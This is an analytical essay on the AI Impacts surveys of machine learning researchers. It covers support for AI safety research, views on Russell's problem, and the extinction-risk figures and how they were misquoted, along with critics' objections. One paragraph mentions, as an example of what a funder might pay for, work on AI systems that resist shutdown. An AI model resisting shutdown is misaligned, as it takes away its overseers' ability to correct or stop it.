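The 2022 survey closed a few months before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot explain the rise in support for safety research up to then. By October 2023, when AI Impacts ran the next survey, the public was using chatbots widely and many prominent researchers had signed open letters about the dangers of AI. Both were plausible reasons to expect a sharp increase in support.

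Grace and colleagues report that 70% of 1,329 respondents in 2023 wanted safety research to have higher priority, compared with 68% in 2022. This two-point increase has a 95% interval from about −4 to +8 points, so it is not clear evidence of a change. Even a clearer difference would have been hard to interpret, because the 2023 sample was drawn from more venues.

Since the scale has no fixed baseline, demand for research could have grown even if the percentage stayed the same. It is also possible that most people open to the idea had already been persuaded by 2022.

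Answers about Russell's problem became a little less extreme between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 41% called it "very important" and 13% put it "among the most important problems in the field", compared with 37% and 21% in 2022, so the total for the top two options fell from 58% to 54%. On difficulty, 36% answered "harder" and 21% "much harder". The total of 57% was the same as in 2022, but a smaller share chose "much harder". Some of this may be noise from the smaller 2022 survey, but the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. Concern about Russell's problem was still far above its 2016 level, but it had stopped growing by these measures.

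Respondents in 2023 still did not generally consider the problem more valuable to work on than others. A later survey of specialists shows how people can take a problem seriously and still hold that view. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts on AI reliability and security to rate technical research areas on how far solving their main challenges would reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Eight areas scored high on importance but not on the prospect of progress, including attempts to find information that a model has but leaves out of its answers.

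O'Brien and colleagues' results can't extend the trend beyond 2023, because they did not ask whether safety research as a whole should have more priority, and they recruited mainly people who had published in the areas they were asking about. Individual areas also received very few ratings, some only three. But 52 of the 53 experts rated at least one area highly on both scales. These specialists, at least, had doubts about particular problems but were optimistic that some safety research could make progress soon.

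## How safety researchers and critics read the results

Most public discussion of the 2022 survey was about extinction. The questions on safety research and Russell's problem got much less attention, partly because of how AI Impacts released the results. It put the answers to all of these questions on its website on 3 August 2022, the day the survey closed, but many journalists and bloggers linked to a shorter post from the following day.

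### What Grace announced

In the shorter post, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) gave one bullet point to the rise in support for safety research and two to the chance of an extremely bad outcome or extinction. Grace left out Russell's problem, but the post covered only a small part of a long survey, so the omission may not mean that Grace considered the question less important.

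Grace described the change on Russell's problem in September 2022, in an interview with Michaël Trazzi for the podcast *The Inside View*. Much of the interview was about whether to slow down AI progress. Grace said the answers had shifted towards the problem being important, valuable to work on and hard, but mistakenly said the top category for value had risen from 8% to 27%, which is roughly the change for the top two categories combined. Stein-Perlman pointed out the error in a comment on the published excerpts, which now show the top category rising from 1% to 8%.

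AI Impacts promoted the priority result more actively after the 2023 survey. In a post on 4 January 2024, which DailyAI quoted, it pointed out that "much more" answers had grown since 2016 and that the respondents were AI researchers in general, not safety researchers.

### What supporters of safety research concluded

The most hopeful reading came from a commenter called Munn, in the August 2022 discussion of Grace's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI.) Munn argued that if AI researchers believe safety research is important, it probably is. Munn also thought safety research needs pressure from academia to win public support and more resources, though that pressure might not be enough.

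The first argument is stronger for some kinds of safety research than for others. Machine learning researchers know how poorly they understand their own systems, so their support is decent evidence that interpretability needs more work. It is weaker evidence about long-term existential risk, which few of them study. The second argument holds even if the researchers are wrong, because governments and donors may listen to them anyway. But expressing support in a survey doesn't commit respondents to anything. A reader of the excerpts from Trazzi's interview welcomed the results and hoped they were not "all talk", which seems a fair worry when only 27% thought working on Russell's problem was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

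A member of the survey team was more cautious than Munn. Commenting in August 2022 on Grace's post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, the team member said that people like the forum's readers could learn little from such surveys about when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. The surveys were mainly useful, in this view, for showing what machine learning researchers think, which matters for other reasons. This is compatible with a modest version of Munn's view, because a politician who has never looked at the arguments might reasonably give a count of opinions some weight, even if someone who has studied them for years should learn little from it.

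Another LessWrong commenter, aog, concluded that most researchers "haven't updated significantly on the last five years of progress". That fits the forecasts, since the aggregate date for an even chance of HLMI had moved only from 2061 to 2059 despite large advances in language models. But aog was commenting on when HLMI would arrive, and the remark doesn't fit the safety questions, where opinion had moved a long way, apparently towards more support for safety research.

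A third commenter described someone with the opposite combination of beliefs, John Carmack, a programmer famous for video games who had just founded an AI company. Carmack put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 55% or 60%, but considered safety work extremely premature because he thought there would be time to fix problems once a system had the abilities of a toddler.

Organizations and journalists who wanted more attention to AI risk mostly used the survey's other results. On 29 August 2022, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours released *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), its long introduction to AI risk. It cited the survey as evidence that many AI researchers see a real chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

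On 28 November 2022, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* that 69% of respondents wanted more attention to AI safety (Piper, 2022). Piper mentioned the figure only in passing, to explain that the view was growing but not unanimous. Piper also quoted Russell's argument, including the words in square brackets that AI Impacts had added for the survey, but did not mention that AI Impacts had just asked hundreds of researchers whether they agreed with it.

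### How the extinction claim spread

The survey had three questions about very bad outcomes. The first was an older question about an "extremely bad" long-run impact of HLMI. Grace came to think its wording was ambiguous, since respondents might have had lesser disasters in mind, and added two questions in 2022. Both asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each went to a different random group of respondents.

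| Outcome | Answers to new questions | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad impact of HLMI | (old question) | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | Less than half |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control AI | 162 | 10% | At least half |

The last two medians are in the wrong order, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances might cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested two explanations: chance, since different people answered each question, and the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general statement that includes it. Chance alone may explain this. With about 150 answers, the true median could lie anywhere between roughly the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the sample, and Grace noted that the middle of the distribution was close to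 the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%.

These numbers understandably attracted more interest than the safety questions. Researchers in most fields would probably like more work on making their technology safe, but few of them think it has a 5% chance of ending humanity. Other websites eventually linked to Grace's post 52 times, with many of the links in copies of the same few articles. One link was in a Fortune article with a headline about growing concern over "extremely bad" AI risks.

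The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome had risen since 2016 but the median had not, so whether that concern had grown depends on the measure. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, published on 8 March 2023, Grace (2023) plotted every person's answer to the old question. Grace thought the most notable change since 2016 was a new group of people at the pessimistic end. A small group like this can raise the mean considerably without affecting the median.

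The survey's findings became less accurate as people repeated them, sometimes within a single article. Piper first reported, correctly, that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the next paragraph, Piper described these respondents as "nearly half of the smartest people working on AI" and the outcome as the annihilation of humanity. On 24 March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that half of the over 700 researchers in a survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote in Time that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

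Melanie Mitchell, who had criticized Russell's argument in 2019, checked the claim on her blog in April 2023 and traced it to the question about losing control. Only 162 people had answered that question, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people, out of more than 4,000 whom AI Impacts had contacted. Mitchell was not convinced that the survey supported the claim. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), a similar check published on the website Warp News on 9 May, called the claim a factoid. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended the article the next day.

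AI Impacts did not answer this kind of criticism at length until 31 October 2025, in its FAQ on the survey's method. It explained that respondents had not skipped the extinction questions, since each version went to only a random part of the sample. In 2023, respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw.

The FAQ's reply is good on the number of answers. If 162 randomly chosen respondents split evenly, the sampling error is about eight points either way, so "about half of respondents" is a reasonable summary for that question. The reply is weaker support for "half of AI researchers", which assumes that the 83% who didn't respond hold similar views. That claim also depends on the choice of question, because fewer than half gave 10% or more on the more general one. In the much larger 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents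 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The popular claim therefore uses a number from the top of the range and applies it to AI researchers in general instead of to respondents.

### What the critics' objections mean for the safety questions

Few critics seem to have addressed the priority question or Russell's problem in late 2022. The main objections came in 2023 and 2024 and were mostly about extinction or the survey as a whole, though some also apply to the safety questions.

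One objection is that the respondents are not experts on risk. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, writing that the respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This is a serious problem for the respondents' estimates of the probability of extinction. It is less of a problem for their views on how much to prioritize safety research, because researchers can notice that nobody can explain why a model fails without forecasting anything. The objection also matters for the questions about Russell's problem, since many respondents may have been judging an unfamiliar argument from one short excerpt.

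In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in early 2024, several researchers criticized the 2023 survey. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had taken part and regretted it. He objected that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and that such talk diverts attention from more urgent harms. The complaint about mechanisms is fair for the extinction questions but less fair for the questions about Russell's problem, because the excerpt describes a mechanism, even if one can doubt how often it would operate.

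Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to be catastrophic, and that they focused on how much to worry instead of on careful risk analysis. The second criticism could also apply to the priority question, which is about how much research society should support and not about which risks justify it. But Dietterich also said that society should fund research to assess each risk and benefit carefully. Much of that research would probably count as AI safety research under the survey's definition, so he might well have answered "more" to the priority question.

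Because of the same breadth, van Erven and someone who expects human extinction could give identical answers for opposite reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them might not have lowered support for safety research, but it would have made the group in favour even more mixed.

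Grace saw this as less of a problem. She told Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Her reading is reasonable if the question is whether researchers want more caution overall. It doesn't help a funder choose between, say, work on discrimination and work on systems that resist shutdown, because people who agree that safety needs more money may disagree about almost every grant.

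In the FAQ, AI Impacts also defends asking researchers about things they can't reliably predict. It argues that people had often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that even rough guesses can disprove this. It adds that policymakers have to bet on some view of the future anyway. The first argument is stronger, and it also applies to the priority question, where a large minority would be enough to show that safety research has support outside its own community. On the second, AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are rough and often need more dedicated analysis, which is close to what Dietterich wanted.

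### Wanting safety research while doubting the worries

A less publicized result from 2022 seems to point the other way. When asked about people's concerns over AI risk, 59% of respondents blamed them largely or entirely on misunderstandings of AI research, while 69% of those asked the priority question wanted more safety research. If both samples represent the respondents as a whole, at least 28% must have held both views, because the two figures add up to 128%.

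That is consistent, because the question was about people's concerns, which could include fears inspired by films about robots that become conscious and hate humanity. Russell begins the excerpt by rejecting the idea that "spooky emergent consciousness" is the main worry, so a respondent could accept his whole argument and still think that most people fear the wrong thing. Others may want more safety research because they consider current systems unreliable or hope it will show that the more dramatic fears are unfounded.

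The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that researchers had come to share the AI safety community's worries. If most of those who wanted more safety research had been thinking of an existential threat, fewer of them would probably have blamed misunderstandings. The two answers are easier to reconcile if many respondents were thinking of ordinary engineering problems. AI Impacts could have tested this by asking which concerns people had misunderstood.

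### Two other studies from 2022

A survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, supports a similar interpretation. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, conducted in May and June 2022, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly produce a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. A reader brought up the survey in the comments on Grace's post.

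This is lower than the 48% in the AI Impacts survey who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but the questions differ. The NLP question's threshold, an all-out nuclear war, might not cause extinction, which should make it easier to agree. But that question also set a deadline of 2100, while AI Impacts asked about the long run and told respondents to assume HLMI would exist. "Plausible" is also vague, and someone who put the chance at 10% might not use the word. The two results are compatible, and both suggest that a large minority of researchers took the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

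If the AI Impacts respondents had similar views to the NLP researchers, nearly half of those who wanted safety research prioritized more (at least 33 of the 69 percentage points) did not agree that such a catastrophe was plausible. This is only a rough indication, because the two fields overlap but are not the same.

In a pilot study published on 28 December 2022, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave introductory texts on AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They asked the researchers how much they liked each text, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field. A series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best, and longer, more philosophical arguments about AI seeking power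 did worst.

One of the texts was Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the source of the survey's excerpt, which ranked around the middle. The exact order means little with 28 participants, but the middling rank suggests that AI Impacts had chosen neither the most nor the least persuasive case for safety research, and that respondents might have rated its importance higher if they had read an argument closer to their own work. Unlike the survey, Gates and Burns showed people whole texts and asked directly about agreement.
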